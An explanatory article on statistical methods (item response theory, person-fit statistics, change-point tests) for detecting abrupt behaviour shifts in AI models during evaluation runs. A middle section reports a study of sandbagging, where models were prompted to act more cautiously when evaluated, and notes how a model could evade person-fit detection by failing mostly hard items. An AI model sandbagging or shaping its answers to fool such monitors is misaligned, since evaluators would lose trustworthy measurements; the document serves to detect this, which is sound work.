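# Detecting abrupt behaviour shifts in AI models during long evaluation runs

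## What an abrupt shift is, and what a detector needs to know

To evaluate an AI model, evaluators give it a set of questions or tasks, score each response, and usually report the share it passed. Detecting an abrupt behaviour shift means using the ordered scores to work out whether the model started to respond differently at some point during the run. Statisticians developed methods for detecting sudden changes in the 1950s, in part to monitor industrial production. Psychometricians, who measure abilities through tests, later adopted these methods to find examinees who ran out of time, stopped paying attention or had seen some of the questions beforehand, as Yu and Cheng recount in *A Comprehensive Review and Comparison of CUSUM and Change-Point-Analysis Methods* (2020).

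A run is one administration of an evaluation to one model, and an item is one scored question or task in that run. If a model passes 80% of the first 250 items in a 400-item run (200 passes) and 50% of the last 150 (75 passes), its score is 275 out of 400, or 68.75%. The usual standard error for such a score is about 2.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 73% and excludes both the 80% and the 50% pass rates.

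A model that passes 80% of the first 250 items in an evaluation and 50% of the last 150 scores 68.75% overall. A model would get the same score if it passed 68.75% of the items throughout, if its pass rate fell steadily from 87.5% to 50%, or if it passed 50% of the first 150 items and 80% of the other 250. The average doesn't depend on the order of the 400 results, but the evidence of a shift is in that order. Someone predicting the first model's pass rate on its next thousand tasks might reasonably expect 80%, 50% or something in between, depending on what happened at item 251.

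### Shifts, drifts and differences

Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, gives the standard definition of a change-point, which is the position after which observations stop following one distribution, P, and start following another, Q. The hypothesis of no change is that P = Q. In the running example, each observation is a pass or a fail, the probability of a pass is 0.8 under P and 0.5 under Q, and the change-point is 250.

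A gradual drift has no such position. Yu and Cheng use models of both cases from research on timed exams. In the hybrid model, an examinee answers normally up to some item and guesses at random from then on. In the gradual change model, the probability of a correct answer declines gradually as time pressure grows. The two can be hard to tell apart on pass/fail data. The run that slides evenly from 87.5% to 50% averages about 76% on items 1 to 250 and 57% on items 251 to 400. That gap is almost four standard errors, so a test that compares the two sides of item 250 would usually raise an alarm there as well. The alarm is evidence that the pass rate was not constant, but concluding that the change was abrupt requires a further argument, from the shape of the record or from something known to have happened at that point.

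A run that stays at 50% from the first item has no change-point either, and its average describes it correctly. A detector can still raise an alarm if its user expected 80% based on earlier runs. That alarm would reflect the gap between the run and the expectation, since nothing changed during the run.

Detecting differences between runs requires another set of tools. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) distinguish change within a session from change between sessions. Their example of change between sessions is GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whose estimated ability on a safety benchmark rose from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 with the November version. No test inside a single run would have found that fall. Evaluators would have had to give the same benchmark to each new version, which Truong and colleagues say they almost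 never do.

Performance can rise abruptly as well as fall. The dissertation *Aberrant Response Detection Using Change-point Analysis* treats the warm-up effect, where an examinee does badly until settling in, as the same kind of abrupt change as running out of time. A sudden rise may also mean that an examinee had already seen the later questions. Similarly, an AI model's performance may rise when it reaches a stretch of items that leaked into its training data. A detector that tests only for declines will miss these rises.

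Song proves that if the recorded feature of the responses has the same distribution before and after a change, no test based on that feature can signal the change more often than its permitted false-alarm rate. Suppose a model switched at item 251 from working problems out to reciting memorised answers, and kept passing 80% of items. The pass/fail results would not show the switch, though response length or timing might.

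### Three formats of run

What can shift at all depends on what the model carries from one item to the next.

Many question-and-answer benchmarks send each item in a fresh context, so the model receives only the current question. Its weights also stay fixed during the run, so earlier items cannot affect its later answers. An apparent shift in such a run must therefore come from the items, the serving setup or the scoring.

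The items are the most obvious cause, because benchmark files often keep the questions on one subject together and the later subjects may be harder for this model. Deliberate underperformance on one kind of question (sandbagging) would also appear as a drop where those questions begin. A change in how the model is served is a rarer cause. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes daily queries over 23 days to 93 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models to customers. Eight of the endpoints changed, a rate of roughly 0.4% per endpoint per day. One change matched a provider's public changelog, which showed that Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. At that rate, a change is unlikely during a run that takes an afternoon, but there is a real chance of one during a run that takes weeks. Scoring errors can also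 lower the pass rate abruptly if the affected items are grouped together. Truong and colleagues report errors in about 8.8% of the items of GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of mathematical reasoning, including a question on which the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

Other evaluators put all items into one growing context, so the model reads its own earlier answers before it gives the next one, and an item's position can affect how the model answers it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, pointed to personality questionnaires on which reversing the order of the questions could change a language model's answers substantially. This finding shows that order effects exist, but it is weak evidence of their size on a scored benchmark today, because it comes from 2023 models and questions without right answers. In the general form given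 by Truong and colleagues, the model's ability at the next item is a function of its current ability, the current item and the outcome on that item. Earlier items may raise ability by teaching the model the expected format, or lower it by filling the context with the model's own mistakes.

An agent, a model that takes many actions with tools, often works in a persistent environment, where the files it wrote, software it installed and messages it sent remain. A configuration file broken at step 900 affects every later step, whether or not the agent's way of working has changed. Over a long session, the agent's behaviour can also drift. It is also unclear what to count as a single item. Truong and colleagues suggest that a task with a definite final check, such as a software bug that is either resolved or not, can be one item however many steps it takes. For open-ended sessions, *Conclusion*,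 the closing chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, lists the meaning of "item" and "response" among the open problems. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes recording each interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback, reducing it to a score, and monitoring the sequence of scores, with each score treated as dependent on the history before it.

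### Item response theory

Whether 50% on items 251 to 400 is a drop at all depends on how hard those items are. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that place respondents and items on a common scale. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Test Speededness Using Responses and/or Response Times*, use its two-parameter model to look for examinees who run short of time:

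P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability level at which a respondent passes it half the time. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability of passing rises around that level.

Let every item have a = 1 and b = 0. A model with an ability of 1.39 then passes each item with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.39)) = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80. It would pass only half of them if its ability were 0, so the running example can be described as a fall in ability of 1.39 after item 250. But the formula depends on ability and difficulty only through their difference. If the ability stays at 1.39 and items 251 to 400 have a difficulty of 1.39, the pass rates are again 80% and 50%. We cannot tell from this run's passes and fails whether the model got worse or the items got harder without other information, such as the results of many other models on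 the same items.

The two-parameter model also assumes that each respondent has a single ability, which is the same for every subject and stays constant from the first item to the last. Lu and colleagues test the hypothesis that ability is constant across all items against the alternative that it changes once, after item k. Finally, the model assumes that responses are independent given ability. If the respondent's ability and the items' parameters are known, knowing the result on item 10 doesn't help predict the result on item 11.

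A breach of one assumption can look like a breach of another. An analyst who assumed a constant 68.75% pass rate in the running example would expect neighbouring items to have the same result 57% of the time. They do so 61% of the time, because the passes are denser in the first part of the run. The responses therefore look dependent, although the only false assumption is that ability is constant. Yu and Cheng cite earlier work that identifies time pressure as one of the most common causes of such dependence in educational tests. Dependence can also look like a change in ability. If a model misreads a passage that five questions depend on, the result is a cluster of failures even though its ability hasn't changed.

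According to *Conclusion*, the two-parameter model and the simpler Rasch model, in which all items discriminate equally, fit AI benchmark data well. This holds for the answers of many AI models taken together, but one AI model's answers on one stretch of items can still depart badly from the fitted model. A detector is meant to find these departures.

### False alarms, power and delay

A false alarm is a signal of change in a run that had none; statisticians call it a Type I error. Power is the probability of a signal when there was a change. Detection delay is the number of items between the change and the signal.

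A crude detector shows how these quantities depend on one another. Suppose evaluators know that the model normally has an 80% chance of passing each item. They split the run into 16 blocks of 25 items and raise an alarm at the first block with 15 passes or fewer. If the pass rate stays at 80%, each block has a 1.7% chance of meeting that threshold, and about 24% of runs produce a false alarm. If the rate drops to 50%, each later block has an 89% chance of meeting it, so the alarm comes about 28 items after the drop on average. Lowering the threshold to 13 passes cuts false alarms to about 2.4% of runs but lengthens the average delay to about 38 items. This stricter rule barely reduces power if the drop comes at item 250, because six blocks remain and the chance that at least one sets off the alarm is more than 99%. If the drop came at item 375, only one block would remain and power would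 be 66%.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes the trade-off between false alarms and delay as the central problem in designing detection procedures, and adds that the significance of a delay depends on the setting. A delay of sixty observations lasts two months at one observation a day, but only one second at sixty a second. In a benchmark of short questions, a sixty-item delay wastes a little computing time, while sixty actions by an agent with access to live systems may have much more serious consequences.

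For continuous monitoring, statisticians often state the false-alarm rate as an average run length, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. If false alarms are about equally likely at every item, a detector with an average run length of 400 will raise at least one false alarm in about 63% of 400-item runs where nothing changes. Keeping that share to 5% requires an average run length of roughly 7,800.

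### After the run or during it

Analysts can look for a shift during a run or after it has finished. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) distinguishes the aims of the two approaches. Retrospective analysis uses a fixed set of data to test whether a change occurred and to estimate where it lies and how uncertain that position is. Live monitoring aims to declare a change as soon as possible after it happens while limiting false alarms. Xie formulates live detection as an alarm time, the first moment at which a detection statistic computed from the scores so far exceeds a threshold.

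Retrospective analysis and live monitoring both test the data repeatedly, so both must account for the added chance of a false alarm. In the running example, the gap between 80% and 50% is more than six standard errors, which would be overwhelming evidence for a split at item 250 chosen in advance. In practice the analyst doesn't know where to split, so they try every position and keep the one with the largest gap. Song warns that a threshold calibrated for a prespecified position may no longer control the false-alarm rate when applied to that maximum. In live monitoring, the analyst tests again as each new result arrives. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) points out that these tests are highly dependent, so the traditional corrections for multiple testing do not carry over directly. It proposes controlling the probability of at least one false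 alarm within a moving window, with thresholds found by simulation.

Retrospective analysis is the natural choice for a benchmark whose log already exists, because it can use all 150 results after the change as well as the 250 before it. Live monitoring makes sense when stopping early is useful, for example because the run is expensive or the agent could do damage.

### What the classical methods take as given

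The block detector worked because its users knew the 80%. If the model's true rate is a steady 70% and they go on assuming 80%, the stricter rule raises a false alarm in about half of all runs instead of 2.4%. Classical methods rely on knowledge of this kind, though not every method needs all of it:

- The parameters of the items. Lu and colleagues take difficulty and discrimination as given when they derive their test, because they cannot compute the likelihood of the responses otherwise, and turn to estimated parameters only in a separate simulation. Exam boards get these values by calibration, that is, by estimating them from the responses of many examinees. AI benchmarks rarely go through it, according to Truong and colleagues; experts or crowd workers typically supply the items without a formal pilot.
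- The ability of the model, or some other baseline for its behaviour before the change. Yu and Cheng note that CUSUM procedures, which keep a running sum of the evidence for a change, are most powerful when the parameters both before and after it are known. *A Latent Variable Model with Change-Points* (2024) observes that one method of 2016 for changes in individual test-takers assumed every parameter other than the change-point to be known.
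- A single dimension of ability, so that a change of subject between items 250 and 251 makes no difference beyond the items' difficulty. Truong and colleagues adopt this as a deliberate simplification and call AI capabilities irreducibly multidimensional. They also cite a study of 591 language models in which one general factor accounted for 66% of the variance across benchmarks, which leaves a third for everything else.
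- Independence of the responses once ability is given. Fresh contexts make this plausible, apart from items that share material. With a growing context or a persistent environment it is doubtful from the start, and Xie argues that such histories make even the weaker assumption of exchangeability, under which the order of the observations would not affect their joint distribution, difficult to justify.

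## Person-fit statistics: is this pattern of answers plausible?

A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a model's pattern of answers is, given the model's ability and the difficulty and discrimination of each item. If calibration on other models has supplied the difficulty and discrimination, an analyst can estimate the ability from the run itself. A model that passes 70% of a benchmark should fail mostly hard items. If it fails many easy items and passes many hard ones, its pattern of answers is improbable even though its score is unremarkable.

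Sinharay's *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) lists detecting test fraud and careless survey answers among the uses of person-fit statistics. One of the most popular is l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams proposed in 1985.

### From the likelihood to l_z

Let X be 1 if the respondent passes an item and 0 if it fails, and let P be the probability of a pass that the IRT model gives for a respondent of that ability. Because responses are independent given ability, the probability of the whole pattern is a product, with a factor of P for each pass and 1 − P for each fail. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over the items, the log-likelihood:

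l = Σ [X log P + (1 − X) log(1 − P)]

This number is hard to interpret by itself. There are so many possible patterns of 400 passes and fails that even the most probable one is usually very improbable, so l is strongly negative for almost any long run. The analyst therefore compares it with the value to expect from a respondent who answers exactly as the IRT model assumes:

E = Σ [P log P + (1 − P) log(1 − P)]

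The analyst also needs to know how far l normally strays from E. Each item adds either log P or log(1 − P) to the log-likelihood, with probabilities P and 1 − P. These two values differ by log(P / (1 − P)), the log odds of passing. The variance of a quantity with two possible values is the product of their probabilities times the square of the difference between them, and the variances of independent items add up:

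V = Σ P(1 − P) [log(P / (1 − P))]²

The standardised difference is the person-fit statistic:

l_z = (l − E) / √V

An l_z of 0 means that the pattern is about as probable as expected for a respondent of that ability. *Lz*, a short note on the statistic, gives the rule of thumb that values below −2 may indicate poor fit and values above 2 may indicate unexpectedly good fit.

Sinharay also gives the numerator in a form that shows what each item contributes:

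l − E = Σ (X − P) log(P / (1 − P))

The table lists how much each of six items adds to l − E for a respondent with an ability of 0. All six items have a discrimination of 1.

| Item | Difficulty | Chance of a pass | Added by a pass | Added by a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.20 | 90% | +0.22 | −1.98 |
| 2 | −1.39 | 80% | +0.28 | −1.11 |
| 3 | −0.41 | 60% | +0.16 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 40% | −0.24 | +0.16 |
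| 5 | 1.39 | 20% | −1.11 | +0.28 |
| 6 | 2.20 | 10% | −1.98 | +0.22 |

For a respondent with an ability of 0, the chances of passing each item add up to 3, so they should pass three items on average. Since all six items discriminate equally, anyone who passes exactly three gets a maximum-likelihood ability estimate of 0, whichever three they pass.

Model A passes the three easy items and fails the three hard ones. The probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 19%, and its log-likelihood is −1.68. The log-likelihood has an expected value E of −3.00 and a variance V of 1.56, so its standard deviation is 1.25. Model A's l_z is therefore (−1.68 + 3.00) / 1.25 = 1.05.

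Model B has the same score but fails the three easy items and passes the three hard ones. The probability of its pattern is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 6 in 100,000. The log-likelihood is −9.66 and l_z is −5.33. Neither the scores nor the abilities estimated from them distinguish the two models.

Few real patterns are as extreme as model B's. Suppose model C fails the easiest item, passes items 2, 3 and 4, and fails the two hardest. Its l_z is −1.03, almost entirely because of its failure on item 1. A respondent with an ability of 0 that answered exactly as the IRT model assumes would get a value this low or lower about 18% of the time. An analyst can't conclude much from one lapse on a short test, but over hundreds of items, repeated failures on easy ones can add up to clear evidence.

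An item that the respondent has a 50% chance of passing contributes nothing to the person-fit statistic, because its log odds are 0. Adaptive tests match each new item to the respondent's estimated ability, because such items reveal the most about it. This makes the test shorter but weakens person-fit analysis, which depends on items that the respondent was very likely to pass or very likely to fail.

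### Why the order of the items makes no difference

All three sums run over the items, so l_z does not depend on item order. It stays the same if an analyst shuffles the rows of a results file, keeping each response with its item.

For example, suppose evaluators gave model B the three hard items first. The results would be pass, pass, pass, fail, fail, fail, as if performance had collapsed halfway through. With the easy items first, they would be fail, fail, fail, pass, pass, pass, as if performance had improved after a warm-up period. If the evaluators alternated hard and easy items, passes and fails would also alternate, with no sign of a shift. l_z is −5.33 in all three cases.

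A low value therefore doesn't show when the odd answers began, or whether they began at any particular point. An abrupt shift can produce a low value, but so can a weakness in one subject that was there from the first item, hard questions that leaked into the training data, or easy questions with wrong answer keys. To tell these explanations apart, the analyst has to examine the answers in order or the items themselves.

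In *Application of Change Point Analysis of Response Time Data to Detect Test Speededness*, Cheng and Shao (2022) distinguish the person-fit approach, which measures how far a human examinee's responses depart from a fitted model, from change-point analysis, which looks for a change within those responses. Testers who have estimated a change-point can discard only the responses after it, whereas they typically discard the entire record of an examinee flagged without one.

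### When a shift looks like lower ability

If all 400 items in the running example have the same difficulty and discrimination, the model's 275 passes put its estimated ability at the level where it has a 68.75% chance of passing each item. The log odds of passing are then the same for every item, so the numerator of l_z is those log odds multiplied by the difference between the actual and expected number of passes. Both numbers are 275, so l_z is 0 regardless of which 275 items the model passes.

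The cause is the estimate of ability. If the evaluators knew from elsewhere that the model's ability was 1.39, at which it should pass 80% of the items, they would expect 320 passes instead of 275, and l_z would be −5.6. When they estimate ability from the same run, the estimate drops to 0.79, which accounts for the entire shortfall. A shift that lowered the chance of passing on every item from the start of the run would be hidden in the same way if it were equivalent to a fall in ability, because the answers would form an ordinary pattern for a weaker model.

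Most benchmarks mix easy and hard items, so a fall in ability partway through does change the pattern of answers. Suppose that each part of the run has equal numbers of easier and harder items. Before the change, the model passes 90% of the easier items and 70% of the harder ones. Afterwards, it passes 66% and 34%. The pass rates for the two parts are still 80% and 50%. Over the whole run, the model passes about 81% of the easier items and 56% of the harder ones, while a model with the same score and constant ability would pass 82.5% and 55%. The difference is small, and l_z averages about −0.45, which is too close to zero to suggest a problem.

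The shift leaves a clearer trace if the items differ more in difficulty. Suppose the model passes 99% of the easier items and 61% of the harder ones before the change, then 88% and 12% after it. The pass rates for the two parts are again 80% and 50%, but l_z now averages about −2.3. In both cases the run mixes results from a strong and a weak respondent, so its pass rate falls less steeply from easy to hard items than it would for a single respondent of intermediate ability. The difference is noticeable only when some items are very easy and others very hard. The same drop from 80% to 50%, at the same item, can therefore be invisible to a person-fit analysis on one benchmark and fairly obvious on another.

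Results from human testing suggest that this difficulty matters in practice. In *Improving Person-Fit Assessment by Correcting the Ability Estimate and Its Reference Distribution*, de la Torre and Deng (2008) tested how well l_z detects examinees who speed up under time pressure or lack motivation. At best, it detected one in eight of those who were speeding (power 0.125) and just over half of those who lacked motivation (power 0.524).

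Power was lower for speeding, the closer analogue of an abrupt shift late in a run, probably in part because the ability estimate absorbs the drop. The cut-off may also contribute. Sinharay notes that l_z varies less than a standard normal variable when ability is estimated, which makes the usual cut-offs too cautious. These figures don't transfer directly to AI benchmarks, because power depends on the number of items, their spread of difficulty and the severity of the change. They do show that an l_z value in the normal range is weak evidence that behaviour didn't change.

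### A trial on language models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied l_z to language models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total, covering refusal of harmful requests, excessive refusal of harmless ones, and truthfulness. Each model answered each item once. The researchers fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each benchmark.

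They chose the two-parameter model because item discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, but the Rasch model still scored better on seven by BIC, which penalises extra parameters heavily. The choice affects person-fit analysis because the log odds of a correct answer in the two-parameter model equal a(ability − b), where a is the item's discrimination and b its difficulty. A failure on an easy item therefore lowers l_z much more if the item has high discrimination, so errors in the estimated discriminations cause errors in l_z.

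For the sandbagging experiment, they used 196 items from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests on which a refusal counts as a pass. They added a system prompt, an instruction that the model reads before the questions, which told the model that it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. The prompt came in three framings, which they call plain, persona and incentive. It also had three scopes:

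- In uniform runs, the instruction to be cautious applied to every item.
- In targeted runs, it applied only to the category of harm on which the model was weakest.
- In triggered runs, it applied only when a certain phrase appeared.

This prompt made the models refuse more, which raised their scores and estimated abilities, whereas ordinary sandbagging lowers them. "Ability" on this benchmark means a tendency to refuse harmful requests, so a deceptive model here is one that appears safer under evaluation than in ordinary use. The formula for l_z treats raised and lowered scores alike, since it depends on whether the passes and fails fall on the expected items. However, these results come from models that acted more cautiously than usual, so they don't measure detection rates for models that hid a skill.

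The researchers flagged a run if its l_z was −0.87 or lower. They set this cut-off at the 10th percentile of 171 models that had answered the same items without the prompt, which fixes the share of false positives at 10%. A standard normal distribution would have put the cut-off at −1.28. The empirical cut-off works even if l_z doesn't follow that distribution, but it assumes that the 171 models were behaving normally and that the next model audited resembles them. The auditor needs the item parameters, but doesn't need earlier results from the suspect model or to know which runs contain the instruction.

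The number of runs that the test flagged depended strongly on the scope of the instruction:

| Scope | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The high rate for targeted runs makes sense given how l_z works. A model's weakest category contains the requests it would normally answer when it should refuse. If it refuses those and behaves as usual elsewhere, it passes items that are hard for it while still failing some easier ones. This resembles a milder form of model B's pattern.

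Under the plain and persona framings, the test flagged only 4 of 21 uniform runs, when about 2 would be expected from the false-positive rate alone. General caution mostly looked like the behaviour of a stricter model. The incentive framing is an exception that the absorption argument doesn't predict. One possible explanation is that an instruction covering every item can raise the chance of refusal much more for some kinds of request than for others, which would make the pattern uneven and lower l_z.

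The number of items mattered less than one might expect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated the plain-framing analysis with 100 items instead of 196 and flagged all 11 targeted runs and 1 of 11 uniform runs. This is encouraging for shorter benchmarks, but the instruction strongly affected an entire category of requests, and detecting a subtler change might require many more items.

A 10% false-positive rate is also high for routine use. If 50 of 1,000 models were sandbagging selectively and the test caught 90% of them, it would flag 45 sandbagging models and 95 genuine ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the rate as a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor is willing to re-examine needlessly. An auditor who treats a flag as a reason to look more closely may find the rate acceptable, but a flag would be a poor basis for an accusation.

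### Comparing ability with an earlier estimate

Uniform changes are hard to detect because the analyst estimates ability from the altered answers. An estimate from an earlier run can serve as a baseline. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from a 40-item test and compared it with its historical value. They flagged a run if the difference exceeded the smallest gap that 40 items can resolve at that ability level. They worked out this gap from how often such tests confuse pairs of models.

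The uniform instruction moved estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units and at most 3.94. On an item with a discrimination of 1, a rise of 1.69 increases the chance of refusal from 50% to 84%. Targeted and triggered instructions moved ability by only 0.24 to 0.35, which would increase that chance from 50% to between 56% and 59%. The comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including all the plain and persona runs that l_z had missed. When a flag from either test counted as a detection, the researchers detected 94% to 97% of runs in each scope.

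The two tests complement each other well because the ability estimate measures a change in the overall level of a run's results, while l_z measures how the passes and fails are distributed around that level. If a flag from either test counts, the combined false-positive rate is at least the person-fit test's 10%, and higher if the ability comparison flags any genuine models that l_z does not.

The comparison also requires a trustworthy earlier measurement. If the model was already sandbagging when evaluators recorded its historical ability, and is sandbagging to the same degree now, the two estimates will agree. An ordinary update can also produce a large gap without any deception, as happened between versions of GPT-3.5. In the running example, an evaluator who had recorded an ability of 1.39 would now find 0.79 for the run as a whole. With 400 items, that gap is more than five standard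 errors, but a model that passed 68.75% of the items throughout the run would produce the same gap.

### How far the trial applies to abrupt shifts

The detection rates above come from only 10 or 11 runs for each combination of scope and framing. At 95% confidence, ten detections in ten runs could reflect a true rate as low as 69%, and seven in ten could reflect anything from 35% to 93%. Under the plain and persona framings, the difference between selective and uniform runs is too large to be explained by this uncertainty, but the apparent differences between framings within the selective runs are not.

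The models were also prompted to be cautious. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that such models may be easier to catch than scheming models that vary their answers more adversarially, and that their experiments do not show whether the methods would detect a model trained to evade them. In their abstract, they claim only to detect "naive sandbagging". A model that could roughly estimate each item's difficulty could, in principle, deliberately fail mostly on hard items. Its l_z would then look normal, and only a comparison with its historical ability would expose the lower score.

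For abrupt shifts, the most important limitation is that the researchers never made a model change its behaviour at a set position in the run. Their instruction applied to every item, to one category, or to items with a trigger phrase. A change after item 250 affects whatever items come next. If the benchmark groups its items by subject, the affected items may form a few complete subjects, and the run will resemble the targeted ones. If the items are in random order, the affected part has the same mix of easy and hard items as the rest, and l_z may reach only the −0.45 calculated earlier. The experiment provides no detection rate for either case.

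## Change-point tests and control charts: when did the answers change?

Change-point tests and control charts use the order of the results, so they can show where a change happened. A person-fit statistic can't, because it stays the same when the results are shuffled. An analyst applies a change-point test once, after the run has finished. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, is updated with each result and can raise an alarm during the run.

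### One ability or two?

Suppose an analyst suspects that a model changed during a run but doesn't know where. They can try every position in turn. For a possible change after item k, they estimate one ability from items 1 to k and another from the remaining items, then work out how much better the pair explains the results than a single ability for the whole run. Sinharay (2016), in *Some Remarks on Applications of Tests for Detecting A Change Point*, gives the statistic for pass/fail items:

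L_k = 2 [l(items 1 to k) + l(items k + 1 to n) − l(all n items)]

L_max = the largest L_k over all the splits tried

Each l is the log-likelihood from the previous section, calculated at the ability that best fits those items. Two abilities can't fit worse than one, because the analyst could set both to the same value. L_k is therefore never negative, and random variation makes it positive in almost every run. L_max is evidence of a shift only if it is larger than random variation would plausibly produce.

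If all 400 items in the running example are equally difficult and discriminating, the best-fitting abilities reproduce the pass rates. The log-likelihood is −248.4 with a single rate of 68.75%. With rates of 80% for the first 250 items and 50% for the last 150, it is −125.1 − 104.0 = −229.1. The difference is 19.4, so L_250 is 38.7. The results are about 250 million times more probable under the two rates than under the single rate.

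Sinharay also describes a one-sided Wald statistic, which divides the gap between the two abilities by its standard error:

W_k = (ability before − ability after) / √(1/I_before + 1/I_after)

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of items determines ability. In the two-parameter model, each item contributes a²P(1 − P), where P is the pass probability at the ability estimated from the whole run. Items with P near 50% contribute the most, although they add nothing to l_z. In the running example, the information is 53.7 before the change and 32.2 after it, so W_250 is 1.39 / 0.223 = 6.2. L_k is equally sensitive to rises and drops, but W_k is positive only for a drop, so an analyst interested only in drops can gain some power by using the largest W_k.

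When the items are interchangeable, an ordinary comparison of two proportions gives nearly the same answer. The pass rates differ by 0.30 and the standard error of the difference is 0.048, so z is about 6.3. IRT is needed when the items differ in difficulty. If items 251 to 400 had a difficulty of 1.39 instead of 0, the two proportions would still differ by more than six standard errors. But the estimated ability would be 1.39 in both parts of the run, so L_250 and W_250 would be 0.

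Analysts usually skip splits near either end of the run. In a 400-item run, a split after item 3 compares three results with 397, and if the model passed all three, the best-fitting estimate of its ability on those items is infinite. Sinharay follows a 1993 recommendation by the econometrician Donald Andrews to exclude 15% of the run at each end, which here leaves the 281 splits after items 60 through 340.

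### What searching costs

A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level if the analyst chose the split in advance. Searching all 281 splits with the same cut-off would produce a false alarm in roughly 40% of runs where nothing changed.

Sinharay gives critical values for 50 normally distributed observations, where the statistic is the t value for the difference between the two parts:

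| Method | Critical value at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| One split chosen in advance | 2.01 |
| Search over 49 splits, drops only | 2.88 |
| Search over 49 splits, drops and rises | 3.16 |
| Bonferroni correction for 49 tests | 3.50 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. This always keeps the overall rate within 5%, but here it is stricter than necessary. The split after item 25 and the split after item 26 assign 49 of the 50 observations to the same sides, so their t values are almost identical. Searching 49 overlapping splits is therefore far less likely to produce a false alarm than running 49 separate experiments.

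For pass/fail items with the outer 15% excluded, the critical value of L_max is 8.85 at the 5% level and 12.35 at the 1% level. For a single planned split, the 5% critical value is only 3.84. Taking square roots converts the 5% values to z thresholds of about 2.97 for the search and 1.96 for the planned split. A Bonferroni correction for 281 splits would raise the threshold to 3.75. For the largest one-sided W_k, the critical values are 2.70 at the 5% level and 3.30 at the 1% level.

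These critical values come from large-sample theory, and Sinharay warns that they are often slightly inaccurate for short tests. An analyst can get more accurate values by simulating several thousand runs on the same items from a model of constant ability, calculating L_max for each run, and using the value that only 5% of the runs exceed.

The running example clears all of these thresholds, but a smaller shift might not. At item 250, the observed pass rates must differ by about 9 percentage points to be significant in a planned comparison, and by about 14 in the search. If the pass rate fell from 80% to 70%, z at the true split would average about 2.3. A planned comparison would then be significant more often than not, but the search would usually miss the change. An evaluator with reason to suspect a particular position, such as the point where the harness restarted or the context window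 filled, should record that position before looking at the results and test it separately.

Excluding the ends makes changes near them harder to detect. If the drop from 80% to 50% came at item 375, z would average about 3.5 at the true split, but the search would stop at item 340. The last 60 items would then combine 35 results from before the drop with 25 from after it, and z at item 340 would average only about 2.2. To find late changes, the analyst has to extend the search towards the end and simulate a new critical value.

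The split with the largest L_k is also the estimate of the change-point, though it is rarely exact. For a drop from 80% to 50% in the middle of a long run, a large-sample approximation puts the estimate within about 25 items of the true position 95% of the time. An evaluator can use it to find which part of the log to read, but not to identify the item that set off the change.

Sinharay tried the method on about 70,000 people who took an adaptive healthcare licensing exam, answering 126 items on average. L_max flagged 5.6% of them at the 5% level and 1.2% at the 1% level. These rates are barely higher than chance alone would produce, which suggests that the theoretical critical values work well for real pass/fail responses. It also means that most of the people flagged may not have changed. Sinharay then raised the cut-off to 16.1, which flagged 0.8% of the examinees, and estimated that only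 a fifth of these flags would be false. An evaluation team that screens hundreds of finished runs faces the same problem and needs a similarly high cut-off, even if each test is valid.

A gradual drift can also produce a large L_max, so the shape of the record still matters. Another of Sinharay's examples uses the average score on the Critical Reading section of the SAT, a US college admission test, for each year from 2000 to 2015. The largest t value was 7.65, far above the 1% critical value of 4.28. The estimated change-point was 2006, which is credible because a major revision of the exam came just before it. But Sinharay describes an upward trend before 2006 and a downward trend after it, not a single step from one level to another.

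### Test-takers who run out of time

Psychometricians have tested these methods most thoroughly on speededness, the effect of a time limit on exam results. In *Detection of Test Speededness Using Change-Point Analysis*, Shao, Li and Cheng (2015) used the likelihood-ratio test to look for a drop in ability, taking the item parameters as known. They obtained critical values by repeatedly shuffling the responses, which breaks up any change without altering the score. According to Cheng and Shao, this procedure detected 60% to 90% of the affected examinees in simulations at the 5% significance level. Shao and colleagues also report that deleting the responses after the estimated change-point greatly improved the ability estimates.

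Deleting rushed guesses makes sense in an exam because they are poor evidence of what the examinee knows. In an AI evaluation, deleting the responses that follow a shift would often be a mistake. If a model gets worse after 250 items, users who give it long jobs will get the worse performance, so an evaluator should report performance both before and after the change.

Cheng and Shao repeated the study with response times instead of passes and fails. In their model, the logarithm of a response time varies around the item's time demand minus the examinee's working speed. They estimated one speed before each possible split and another after it, and looked for an increase. Their simulations covered tests of 40, 60 and 80 items with 1,000 examinees each, of whom 10% or 30% came under time pressure. The change typically came 60% or 70% of the way through, and its position varied either little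 or widely between examinees. They ran each condition 50 times.

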